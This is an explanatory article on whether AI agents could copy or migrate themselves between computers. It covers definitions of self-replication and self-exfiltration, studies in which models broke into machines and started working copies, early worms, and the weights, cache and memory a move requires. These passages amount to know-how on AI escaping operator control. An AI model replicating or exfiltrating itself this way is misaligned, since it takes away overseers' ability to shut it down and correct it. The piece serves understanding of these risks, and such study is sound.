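# Could an AI move itself between different computer systems, and how hard would it be?

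## What would it mean for an AI to move itself to another computer?

Present-day AI systems are software, made up of files on a disk and programs running on processors, so a second computer with the same files and enough power can run the same system. Engineers copy AI models between machines every day. Since at least 2023, AI safety researchers have studied whether an AI could copy itself, with nobody directing it, onto machines its operators do not control.

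The central step is usually called self-replication, in which an AI starts a separate working copy of itself on another machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR all identify it as a key ability in scenarios where people lose control of AI. It matters because people can stop an AI on one machine by switching it off there, but an AI that has spread keeps running until somebody disables every copy. Both companies have nonetheless made it less prominent in their own rules over time. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but no longer did by 2026, and OpenAI moved it into a research category that does not delay a release.

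### What a working AI consists of

Suppose a charity rents a server from a cloud company and installs an AI agent on it to merge ten years of donation records into one database. By mid-afternoon, the agent has finished six years, is partway through the seventh, and has noted that one year's files use a different date format.

This agent runs on a trained model, which is made up of weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. Developers store the weights in large files. Each number is called a parameter, so a model "with nine billion parameters" has nine billion of these numbers. In an ordinary agent, the weights stay the same while it works. The charity has chosen an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

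A model's weights do nothing until software runs them. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and the program that loads the weights and runs them on a particular machine is called inference software. A language model's output is text, which can't change a database, for example, by itself. That takes a harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, carries out the commands it writes, and feeds the results back. A model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps is called an *agent*. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

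The AI also has a running state, which is everything it holds at a given moment beyond its weights. For the charity's agent, that includes the six finished years, the note about dates and the list of what remains. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists conversation history, plans, scratch-pads, checkpoints, logs and generated files among the things a harness stores. Some running state exists only in the machine's working memory. For example, a language model keeps temporary numbers about the text it has read, called a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process that text again. Losing the cache causes a delay but no loss of information, because a machine with the weights and the text can recompute it. Losing the notes and the log is worse, because their contents aren't stored anywhere else.

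When somebody claims that an AI has copied "itself", it matters whether they mean the model or the whole system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model and treats the results of intermediate calculations as temporary runtime data. A stored system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task, can be a core component of the system without being part of the model. Copying only the model therefore leaves behind its instructions, tools and work.

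The charity's agent has all its parts on one server, but commercial agents are often more spread out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that separates the log of everything that has happened, the harness, and the sandbox (an enclosed environment where the model can run code and edit files). The engineers had first put all three in one container, and they lost the session whenever the container failed. In the later design, a new harness can read the log and resume from the last event. An agent's work therefore already moves between machines routinely, while the operator oversees it and the weights stay where they are. This also means that the question "where is the AI?" can have several correct answers at once.

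### Four events that go by the same name

Suppose the charity's agent now does something on a stranger's computer. People may say it has "escaped", which could mean any of at least four events.

| Event | What runs on the stranger's computer | What happens if the charity shuts its own server down |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at a distance | Commands or programs sent by the agent | The agent stops |
| Starting another model | A different AI | The agent stops, the other AI runs on |
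| Self-replication | A separate working copy of the agent | The original stops, the copy runs on |
| Migration | A copy that carries on with the seventh year of records | The work continues elsewhere |

Acting on a computer from a distance looks the most like an escape, but the AI itself does not move. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later investigated the incident. *…but have the weights left the server?* (2026), a blog post on the incident, called on OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer, though its author conceded that this possibility did not seem all that likely. One participant in the forum thread *but have the weights left the server* knew of no disclosure that OpenAI's weights had been breached, and no other reason to believe it. The location of the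 weights still matters, because an agent can break into a distant computer by sending commands over a network while its model stays in the developer's data centre, and the developer can then stop the agent by stopping inference. But the developer first has to notice that something is wrong, which by the post's account took OpenAI days, and programs the agent left behind may keep running.

An agent can also install and start a different model. Air and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which outsiders can use only through a connection to the developer's servers. Because those models had no access to their own weights, the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, to install on the target machine. The test measures how well a model can install an AI, but none of these models moved itself to another machine.

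In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) do not count an AI installing a different open-source model or agent as self-replication. They argue that a true replica could replicate again, while the installed model or agent could not. The second claim is out of date, because the package that Claude installed included a harness, and in other runs the same Qwen model, equipped with a harness, copied itself onward. An AI could therefore release a different AI that nobody controls, even while remaining under its own developer's full control.

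Pan and colleagues give the most exact definition of self-replication. An AI system must autonomously create "a running, separated copy of itself, which has the same functionality", on a device it has access to. *Running* means that the replica has to be a live service that can take instructions, not just a copy of the files. *Same functionality* means that the harness has to be copied along with the weights. *Separated* means that the replica survives if the original is shut down, which disqualifies any model that exists only on its developer's servers. An agent built on such a model could copy its harness to a hundred computers, but every copy would still rely on the developer's servers for inference and would stop if the developer turned that service off. Pan and colleagues therefore tested mainly open-weight models.

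Other definitions are similar but differ in what they include. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, refer to deploying "a complete, functional replica" onto other machines without human supervision. Air and colleagues include breaking into the target machine, which Pan and colleagues leave out by assuming the AI already has access. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, write for Anthropic about "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model deploys and propagates itself without human control. They compare the result to a worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help, and note that such an AI could either carry its weights along or download them again from a public site. Air and colleagues saw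 agents choose the download unprompted in some runs. Both routes put the same files on the new machine, but one can be a good deal harder than the other.

None of these definitions requires copying the running state. A replica of the charity's agent could satisfy all of them and have no record that the original had already finished six years of donations. In the longest chain that Air and colleagues ran, each new copy received the weights, the harness and the original prompt, which is enough to start an assignment but not to resume one. Migration is self-replication after which the work continues on the new machine and the original may stop. Copying a file leaves the original file in place, so a "move" is a copy followed by the end of the original.

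### Who is in control afterwards

A related term, self-exfiltration, refers to an AI copying its own weights out of its developer's control. In September 2023, Jan Leike, who then co-led work on aligning advanced AI at OpenAI, discussed it in "Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability", a post on the site *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. His rule of thumb for whether you control a model, as quoted in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, is "is the model running on your servers". Once the model runs on someone else's server, even its legal owner can only contact that server's administrator, who may be slow or unwilling to help. Leike also thought exfiltration was probably impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are so easy to make and so hard to find.

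By this test, an AI that replicates or migrates leaves its operator's control when the operator cannot shut down the new machine. A copy on another server in the same company's data centre is a replica by Pan and colleagues' definition, but the company can still turn it off. If an AI copies itself to a stranger's machine, the operator still controls the original, but if it migrates there, the operator may have nothing left to control.

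The rule needs some care in the charity's case. The charity rents its server, so it controls the server through a cloud company, which works because the company responds to its customers. The rule is also hard to apply to the open-weight model, because its developer gave the weights away and never controlled the copies. The charity's agent could therefore replicate itself across the internet without exfiltrating any secret. A closed model could instead self-exfiltrate without self-replicating, by sending its weights to an outside disk where nobody runs them. That would still be a serious loss, because somebody could run the model later.

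### How studies decide that a copy has succeeded

Researchers measure an AI's progress in stages. Generally, the AI has to reach a machine, gain the right to run programs there, transfer the files, start the model and get a working reply. Pan and colleagues use four milestones. Air and colleagues use eight, four for getting into the machine and four for setting up the copy.

Success rates from different studies are not directly comparable, because the tests begin at different points and define success differently. Pan and colleagues give the AI access to a machine, but count a trial as successful only when both the model and the agent software around it run and respond. Air and colleagues require the AI to break into a machine, and their basic test ends once the copied model answers a request. They report separately on whether the copy can go on to make another, which is a stricter test.

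Some tests do not run the stages in sequence. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, scores component tasks separately, and the institute does not claim that success on all of them guarantees end-to-end replication. Even a model that completes each of five stages 90% of the time would complete all five only about 59% of the time, if failures at each stage are independent. Retries can raise that figure, while a mistake that goes unnoticed until a later stage can lower it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that loss of control would require systems to combine several abilities over long periods in real environments, and that the systems of the time could not do this. Three months later, Air and colleagues ran the laboratory sequence from break-in to working reply, but this did not test performance over long periods or in real environments.

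### What "hard" can mean

All of these stages concern capability, which is whether an AI can do something if it tries. Propensity is whether it tends to try. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensities as how often and why AI systems use abilities that undermine control, and Leike likewise noted that a model able to leave would not necessarily choose to. A single percentage can mix the two. In the 124 basic runs that Air and colleagues gave it, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in 77 and produced a working copy in nine. That is 19% of the runs in which it tried and 7% of all runs. The 19% figure is the one that bears on difficulty, because the 7% figure also counts refusals.

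How hard the move is depends partly on how much ability the model needs, including whether it can plan a long task, notice an error and recover. It also depends on how much the model needs to know beforehand about the machine it is moving to. Pan and colleagues set the task without any detailed procedure. Air and colleagues' prompt laid out the main steps, but in their longest chain it gave no information about the later targets. A model that is told nothing about a machine may still know something useful, since language models have usually read a great deal of public documentation about common systems during training.

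The AI would also need a machine with enough memory, a fast enough connection, time and perhaps money. Within a generation of models, the larger ones tend to be more capable, and Pan and colleagues saw success rise from 10% with a 14-billion-parameter model to 70% with a 123-billion-parameter one. But fewer computers can run a larger model. Zhou and Freeman consider small models on cheap household devices, where suitable machines are plentiful and the number of copies might take days to double.

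## Does a program need intelligence to copy itself?

Programs with no intelligence have copied themselves between computers since the early 1970s, and two decades before that a mathematician had worked out how a machine could reproduce. In the Fudan tests, larger models copied themselves more often than smaller ones, which suggests that ability helped them.

### Von Neumann's machine

In December 1949, John von Neumann, who had helped design some of the first electronic computers, lectured at the University of Illinois on automata, machines that follow fixed rules. He discussed an apparent contradiction. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a full description of it and rules for assembling it, so it should be more complicated than the machine it builds. But living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over evolution, more complicated ones.

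Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container, surrounded by an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts. It has three components:

- The constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns one description into two without acting on it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.

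Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The controller first has the copier make two copies of φ(X). It then has the constructor build X, which uses up one copy. Finally it attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair. So far the machine has only built something else. But X can be any machine, including A + B + C itself, and in that case

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

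The offspring has everything its parent started with, so it can do the same again.

The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to duplicate. This avoids an endless regress in which a complete plan of the machine would need to include a plan of the plan, and so on. Von Neumann's description covers only A, B and C, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Both machines can go on reproducing, and the population grows, if there are three copies of the description, but with only two the parent gives away its last one and cannot reproduce again.

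The description can also include an extra device, D, that plays no part in reproduction. The offspring then carries D and passes it on. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on mid-twentieth-century self-reproducing machines, attributes the design's generality to von Neumann's desire for machines that could reproduce, do arbitrary useful work, and evolve.

Von Neumann concluded that "complication is degenerative below a certain minimum level", meaning that machines below that level can build only machines simpler than themselves. Machines above it can build others that are at least as complicated as they are. He thought the minimum was probably in the millions of parts for machines made of simple parts like his, but he had no good estimate and admitted that nobody knew how to measure complication. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later formalized the idea and proved that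 a threshold exists and that, in most cases, offspring rank strictly lower than their parents in their capacity to generate others.

Nothing in von Neumann's self-copying machine understands anything, even though his term "complication", meaning the difficulty of what a machine can do, may sound like intelligence. The constructor follows instructions, the copier duplicates them, and the controller only triggers the other two. Bacteria also reproduce without a brain. Von Neumann's design can do more than copying requires, because its constructor can build any machine that somebody can describe. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls such universality "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to replicate.

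The figure of millions of parts doesn't carry over to software either. Von Neumann's machine has to assemble its copies from girders and switches, whereas a program copies itself onto a computer that somebody else has built, with an operating system that already stores files and starts programs. In his terms, the receiving computer is the constructor and the program is the description. Von Neumann warned that choosing parts that are too large defines the problem away, and the parts available to self-copying software include whole working computers. How much a self-copying program must do therefore depends on how much the receiving computer does for it.

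### Three programs that travelled

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American firm BBN, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Creeper is often called the first computer virus, but Ray Tomlinson, who wrote a later version, described it as a demonstration in OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014). Thomas was working on a system called RSEXEC, which would let a program move to a less busy computer or to the one that held the data it needed. RSEXEC packed up the program with its data and sent both to another copy of RSEXEC, which unpacked them and started the program. Creeper could visit only computers whose operators had agreed to install RSEXEC, which limited it to at most 28 or so machines, all with the same operating system.

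Creeper was closer to migration than to self-replication because it took its data with it and at first ran in only one place at a time. Tomlinson's version sometimes left a running copy behind. He also wrote a program called Reaper to find and stop the copies, which was easy because there were so few places to look. According to Tomlinson, moving programs around to share work did not catch on at the time because it was simpler to buy another computer or move the data.

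*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes software that Xerox researchers in Palo Alto ran on a network of more than 100 nearly identical computers called Altos. The software spread across idle machines, mostly at night. A running copy contacted one machine after another until an idle one replied, then sent it a request to restart and load the program over the network. Nobody could force an Alto to restart remotely, so the method worked only because the machines had software that accepted such requests. The new machine generally received a copy of the running program, including its current data, and a start-up routine filled in whatever differed, such as the machine's number on the network.

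One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines crashed. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted in transit, which broke its start-up routine. The worm kept loading the faulty program onto new machines, which promptly crashed. It stopped only when the researchers broadcast a built-in emergency signal, by which time about 100 machines were down. Von Neumann had predicted that most random changes to the reproducing parts of his machine would be fatal in this way. A person copying the program by hand would probably have looked for the fault after a few crashes, but the worm had no way to detect that anything was wrong.

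On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm without permission onto an internet of about 60,000 computers. It broke in through software flaws, weak passwords and trusted connections between machines. *Internet Computer Virus* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives two estimates of how far it spread. The press figure of about 6,000 computers assumed that the whole internet matched one university, where an estimated tenth of the machines were infected. A Harvard researcher who asked users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000.

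The worm could run only on VAX computers and Sun-3 workstations that used versions of the Berkeley Unix operating system. The GAO report and the RFC Editor's *Helminthiasis of the Internet* both name these two types of machine, and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University wrote that the program "would only infect" them. The worm was limited to these machines because a processor can carry out only instructions written in its own code. The two types used different codes, so Morris had to prepare a version for each before he released the worm.

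*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that the worm transferred both versions to a new machine and tried each in turn, without checking which type of machine it had reached. Neither version ran on a third type of machine. The program had room to list twenty such files, presumably for more types of machine, but Morris had supplied only two. One of its break-in methods worked only on VAX computers and failed on Suns, and the worm could not look for methods beyond those Morris had given it. Within about a day, researchers at Berkeley published repairs for the software flaws, and most sites had got rid of the worm by the evening of 4 November.

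### Foreseen and unforeseen targets

In all three cases, people had done the thinking beforehand. A target is *foreseen* if someone has already provided a version of the program that runs on it and a way to start it there. Copying to a foreseen target needs no intelligence. On an unforeseen target, something is missing or different, and the program fails unless it can work out what to do.

If the charity from the previous section rented a second server identical to the first, a short script could copy the agent across, regardless of how capable the agent was. In von Neumann's terms, the AI would be the device D, which the copying machinery reproduces but does not use. If the second server instead had a different processor, too little disk space and a missing piece of software, the script would stop at the first error. A capable agent could read the error message, find out what was missing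 and try something else, and how far it got would depend on its ability.

A designer can foresee a type of machine without knowing about any particular one. Morris had probably never heard of most of the computers his worm reached. So an AI copying itself to a machine nobody described to it is weak evidence of ability if the machine is a common type and the steps are standard. It is much better evidence if the AI had to discover a difference and adjust to it. The evidence is also weaker if someone gave the AI a detailed procedure, because following one is roughly what Morris's worm did.

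There is no sharp boundary between copying that needs intelligence and copying that doesn't, because a simple program can handle some variety by working through a list, as the Morris worm did with its two versions. A longer list would have let it reach more machines without making it more intelligent. Other people can also extend the list. When a software company publishes a program for ten kinds of computer, an AI that can find and install the right edition doesn't have to write its own. A worm driven by a language model might handle computers that aren't on any list by working out the missing step when it arrives.

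Evolution is another way to cope with unforeseen surroundings, and it needs no intelligence. Von Neumann noted that a random change to his machine's description would most probably be fatal but might occasionally be harmless, and then its offspring would inherit the change. Living things have adapted to new places this way, but it takes enormous numbers of copies because nearly all the changes are useless. A program that has to send gigabytes of weights with every copy would be very poorly suited to it.

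### What earlier writers expected

Writers imagined a program that could deal with unforeseen targets long before anyone could build one. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program, P-1, that follows telecommunications links to other computers and tries to break into them. It remembers its failed attempts and adjusts later ones, and each new copy receives everything learned so far. After three years, it has taken over almost every computer in the United States and can converse in English. Its intelligence develops as a result of its spreading, but it still needs human help to take control of a well-guarded military computer.

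Later writers usually assumed that the AI was already intelligent. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain drives, or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His best-known example is a robot built only to play chess. It would have a reason to break into other computers, because more computing power would improve its chess. It might also have a reason to copy itself, because the copies could play more games.

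In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted easy copying among the advantages of digital minds, since software can be copied exactly until the available hardware is full. He also expected that an AI with exceptional hacking ability could seize computing resources over the internet and escape confinement by exploiting security holes.

Sceptics had two different replies, one of them about hardware. In a 1981 article on science fiction's computers in the magazine *Byte*, Donald Byrd objected that Ryan expected far too much of 1970s IBM mainframes, and suggested that he could have set the story in the 1990s, on imaginary later machines. In the novel, P-1's 20,000 mainframes have 5,800 megabytes of memory between them, or about 0.29 megabytes each, so no single one could hold the whole program. P-1 pays for the development of a four-gigabyte memory large enough to hold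 all of it, but once it moved there, it would have depended on a machine that existed nowhere else.

The other reply came from Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who co-founded the brain-research company Numenta. He told the audience at a 2014 event that AI is not inherently dangerous but the ability to self-replicate is (steve.blog, *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, 2014).

### What the arguments depend on

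If Omohundro's argument is right, a sufficiently advanced AI has a reason to copy itself, but the argument doesn't establish how advanced the AI must be to succeed. Bostrom fills this gap by assuming an AI with exceptional hacking ability, rather than showing how much ability is needed. Either argument supports a prediction about a particular model only if the model can handle targets nobody prepared for it and enough of those targets can run it. Trials on unfamiliar machines, without a supplied procedure, provide evidence about the first condition. For the second, researchers would have to compare the model's requirements with existing computers.

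Hawkins's position requires that designers can build intelligence without the ability to replicate. Von Neumann's D shows that the two can be separate. They are much harder to separate in an agent that can already run commands, move files and start programs, because copying takes the same abilities. The copies in the Fudan and Palisade studies came from general-purpose models that nobody built to replicate, which is evidence against his position.

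Objections about quantity, like Byrd's, stop applying as computers improve. Many phones now have more memory than all of P-1's mainframes combined. A stronger hardware objection would be that an AI's knowledge lies in the physical structure of one machine, as a person's presumably lies in one brain, so moving it would mean measuring and rebuilding that structure. Von Neumann's reasoning suggests this would be hard. He held that an existing machine, whose parts connect in all directions, is harder to copy than a description, which one can read from end to end. He also thought nobody knew where the brain keeps its memories.

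One can test the stronger form of the objection by loading an AI's stored numbers onto a second machine and checking whether the same abilities appear. Engineers do this with present-day models every day, and the abilities do appear, so the stronger form is wrong about those models. Byrd's weaker objection still applies to any model that needs more memory or processing power than most computers have.

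## What has to be carried over, and will it run on a different kind of machine?

The Morris worm had to carry a separate version for each type of computer because it consisted of machine code. An AI agent consists mostly of numbers and text, which depend much less on the type of computer. If the charity moves its agent to a server with processors from a different manufacturer, some parts of the agent will work unchanged and others will need replacing. The new server also may not have room for the whole agent.

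### How much each part depends on its machine

The weights depend least on the machine. They are a long list of numbers in a standard format, often two bytes each, and any computer with software for that format reads the same values. Two much smaller files go with them, and neither is specific to a processor. A configuration file records how many layers the model has and how the numbers fit together, and a vocabulary file lists the model's tokens, which are the words and pieces of words it divides text into. Software can also divide one set of weights among several processors. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a model that researchers spread over 15 television boxes.

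Inference software is the part that depends most on the machine. Running a language model means multiplying huge grids of numbers, usually on a graphics processor, or GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. Programmers compile the multiplication routines for particular chips, and tuning software often picks the fastest variant for each chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same tuning search on three generations of Nvidia GPU. The chosen variant differed between generations for six of nine typical calculations.

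The charity should therefore install a version of the inference software made for the new server instead of copying the old one. Popular inference software has versions for most common chips. Zhou and Freeman report that a nine-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. A closed model is harder to move because its developer may run it on private software. The AI would then need that software as well as the weights, and would have to adapt it if the new processors were different.

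The harness is ordinary code, often in a language that runs on nearly every operating system. Air and colleagues gave their open-weight models general-purpose harnesses that anyone can download. If a harness is tied to one place, it is usually because of what it connects to. The charity's harness contains a database password, the names of some folders, and a network address that works only inside the charity's network. On the new server, it might start without errors and then fail the first time it looks for a donation record.

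Some of the running state is easy to copy because it is stored in files, including the agent's notes, its conversation and the six finished years of records. But suppose the agent has also started a separate program, which is halfway through converting the seventh year. That program's progress is in the old server's working memory, possibly in a form that the new server can't use.

### Moving a program while it runs

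Computer scientists call this problem process migration. A running program consists of its instructions, the contents of its memory and its current place in the instructions. Copying all three to an identical computer is fairly simple, but a different kind of processor can misread even a single number. Some processors store the number 1 in four bytes as 0, 0, 0, 1, and others store it as 1, 0, 0, 0. If the bytes were copied unchanged from the first type to the second, the second would read the number as 16,777,216. Memory also contains many addresses that point to other places in memory, and the data they point to may be stored elsewhere on the new machine.

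In 1998 Peter Smith and Norman Hutchinson of the University of British Columbia described Tui, a system that moved running programs between four families of processor. Tui stopped the program, found every value in its memory and translated each one for the destination machine. There it rebuilt the memory and resumed the program. Each program needed a version already compiled for the new processor, so the target was foreseen, in the previous section's sense. Tui also needed the type of each value, because the same four bytes could be a number, an address or four letters of text. The programming language C lets programmers treat one type of value as another, and Tui could not move programs that did this too freely.

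Christopher Clark and colleagues took the opposite approach in their 2005 work on live migration of virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system, that runs on a physical one. Their system copied the virtual machine's entire memory while the virtual machine kept running, then sent again whatever had changed, and repeated this until little was left. It then paused the virtual machine, sent the remainder and resumed it on the new computer. The shortest pauses lasted about 60 milliseconds.

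Clark's system copied values without interpreting them, as von Neumann's copier does with a description. It therefore worked for any program, including ones that Tui could not have moved. But because it translated nothing, both computers needed compatible processors. They also needed the same virtualisation software, already installed, and access to shared storage, so that the disk could stay where it was. Cloud companies now routinely use this kind of migration between their own machines, which they can set up to meet these requirements, but a stranger's computer might not meet them.

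### Why a language model is an easier case

A language model generates one token at a time, and it can recompute all its other intermediate results from its weights and the text so far. After each token, the text is therefore a complete record of the model's progress. Most ordinary programs never reach a point where such a simple record is enough, unless a programmer builds one in.

So nobody has to translate the model's working memory the way Tui did. The charity can send the text, and the new server can rebuild the key-value cache in whatever form suits its processors. This also saves a lot of copying, because the cache is much larger than the text.

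A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, several parallel units called heads compare the current token with the earlier ones. For each token, every key-value head stores two lists of numbers: a key, which the model uses to judge how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information it then draws from the token. The length of each list is the head size. So

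cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, its cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs a cache of about 13 GB, nearly as large as the model's 16 GB of weights. The text itself takes about 0.4 MB, so the cache is more than 30,000 times larger.

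Sending that cache over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 105 seconds, while sending the text would take a few thousandths of a second. Rebuilding the cache from the text takes roughly four thousand trillion arithmetic operations, which an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020, could do in about half a minute at half its top speed. Sending the text and rebuilding the cache can therefore be faster than sending the cache.

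This benefit doesn't extend to programs the agent has started. It's simplest to let the half-finished conversion finish before the move, or to restart it afterwards from the original records. But if it has already written half of the seventh year into the database, restarting it might enter those donations twice. The agent can avoid this only if its notes record what the program had done, so good notes can matter more than the type of processor.

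### Does the copy behave in the same way?

The new server will rebuild the cache with slightly different numbers. Computers round the result after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number disappears in the rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then a total of 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among many small units, and different GPUs split them differently.

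These differences are tiny, but they can change the text. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compare two runs of the same model on the same question. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

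Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve arrangements, varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). They set the models always to choose the most probable token, which should have removed all randomness. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition still had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the arrangements, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both kinds of variation disappeared on that test when the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

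The competition has only 30 problems, so nine points amounts to fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. The larger test is better evidence about ability, and it suggests that a copy on a different GPU is about as good at mathematics as the original, even when it words its answers differently.

A model's wording very often changes when it moves to a different GPU. Cooper and colleagues compared three models on three generations of Nvidia GPU, again with the most probable token chosen every time. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. The text can also change when the model stays on one GPU. When they repeated runs with different combinations of requests in each batch, up to 25% of the comparisons differed. The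 company Thinking Machines Lab had traced this effect in 2025 to routines that add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. A new driver or software library can also change the computed values, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). An operator who wanted a copy to produce identical text would need more consistency than most models have on their own servers.

Engineers can get much closer to identical text. Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that add numbers in the same order on every GPU. This removed the differences in eleven of their twelve combinations of model and test, and in the twelfth only one problem still differed. They tested only Nvidia GPUs, and they describe exact agreement between different manufacturers' chips as an open problem. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, included a chip from the Chinese company Huawei and found that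 a model's probabilities varied between runs about as much as on Nvidia's. But they compared each chip only with itself, so their result doesn't show how closely the charity's new server would match the old one.

Rounding did not stop the copies in Air and colleagues' longest chain from working. The original and the first two copies ran on Nvidia A100s. The last copy ran on an H100, from Nvidia's next generation of data-centre GPUs, and was still fully operational.

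A move can also change the text that the model reads. The standard prompt for one of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested includes the current date. When they ran tests on different days, the changed date alone altered the answers to as many as 38% of problems. An agent on a new server would see a different machine name, different folders and different error messages, any of which could affect what it does next.

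### How much memory the new machine needs

The memory that the weights take up is simply

number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates the total memory a model needs by adding the key-value cache and about 2 GB for other software to the size of its weights. Engineers can reduce the bytes per parameter by rounding each weight to a shorter number, which is called quantisation. Two bytes is common, one byte usually works well, and Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes for models that store most weights in four bits.

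| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model for a 32 GB gaming GPU, by Epoch AI's estimate | 40 billion | 0.54 | 22 GB | One gaming GPU |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 2 (assumed) | 54 GB | One 80 GB A100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | About 1 | 119 GB | Two 80 GB H100s |
| A frontier model of the size Nolan reports | 5 trillion | 1 (assumed) | 5,000 GB | 63 GPUs of 80 GB each |

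Air and colleagues tested the two Qwen models. The "A10B" in the larger model's name means it uses only about ten billion of its parameters for any one token. This makes it faster, but the machine still has to hold all 122 billion, because different tokens use different parameters. Air and colleagues estimate that renting two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour and renting one A100 costs $1 to $2.

The last row is much less certain, because the leading developers rarely publish the size of their models. Nolan writes that some frontier models "are thought to have upwards of 5 trillion parameters". The weights of such a model would fill 63 of these GPUs, and it would need more memory to process text. Four-bit weights would reduce that to 34 GPUs, and newer GPUs with more memory would reduce it further. Even then, the model would need dozens of processors with very fast connections between them, which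 in practice means a data centre. The model would also have to get its weights past its developer's security.

Quantisation changes the copy more than switching GPUs does, because it alters the weights. Epoch AI notes that the most extreme forms noticeably reduce the quality of a model's output. An AI that quantised itself to fit on a smaller machine might therefore become less capable, and so less able to move again.

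Long texts also use up memory. Epoch AI's estimate for the gaming GPU assumes 8,000 tokens of text, with a cache of about 7 GB. At 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 16 GB, and the 40-billion-parameter model no longer fits. Agents often work with far more text than that. The design of the model also makes a large difference, since Llama 3.1 8B needs less than a sixth as much cache per token.

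These calculations apply only if the weights stay fixed while the model works, as they do in ordinary agents today. A model that kept learning in use would be harder to move, because it would store part of what it learned in its weights. The charity could no longer download a fresh copy of the model and add the agent's notes, because the public copy would lack those changes to the weights. If learning had altered all the weights of a 122-billion-parameter model, the data that exists nowhere else would grow from a few megabytes of text to 119 GB.

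The model might need to bring even more data if it is to keep learning after the move. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for every parameter, usually at four bytes each. For 122 billion parameters, that comes to 976 GB, about eight times the size of the weights. Training only a small add-on with 1% as many parameters would avoid most of this, and the add-on itself would take up only a gigabyte or two.

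### How far behind are the models that fit on ordinary machines?

Most computers can't hold the most capable models, so how many computers an AI could move to depends on what smaller models can do. Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind with the best open-weight models that fit on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming GPU that cost less than $2,500. On average, the smaller models reached the same scores 6.3 months later on a combined index of several tests, a little over 7 months later on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months later on a ranking by users' preferences.

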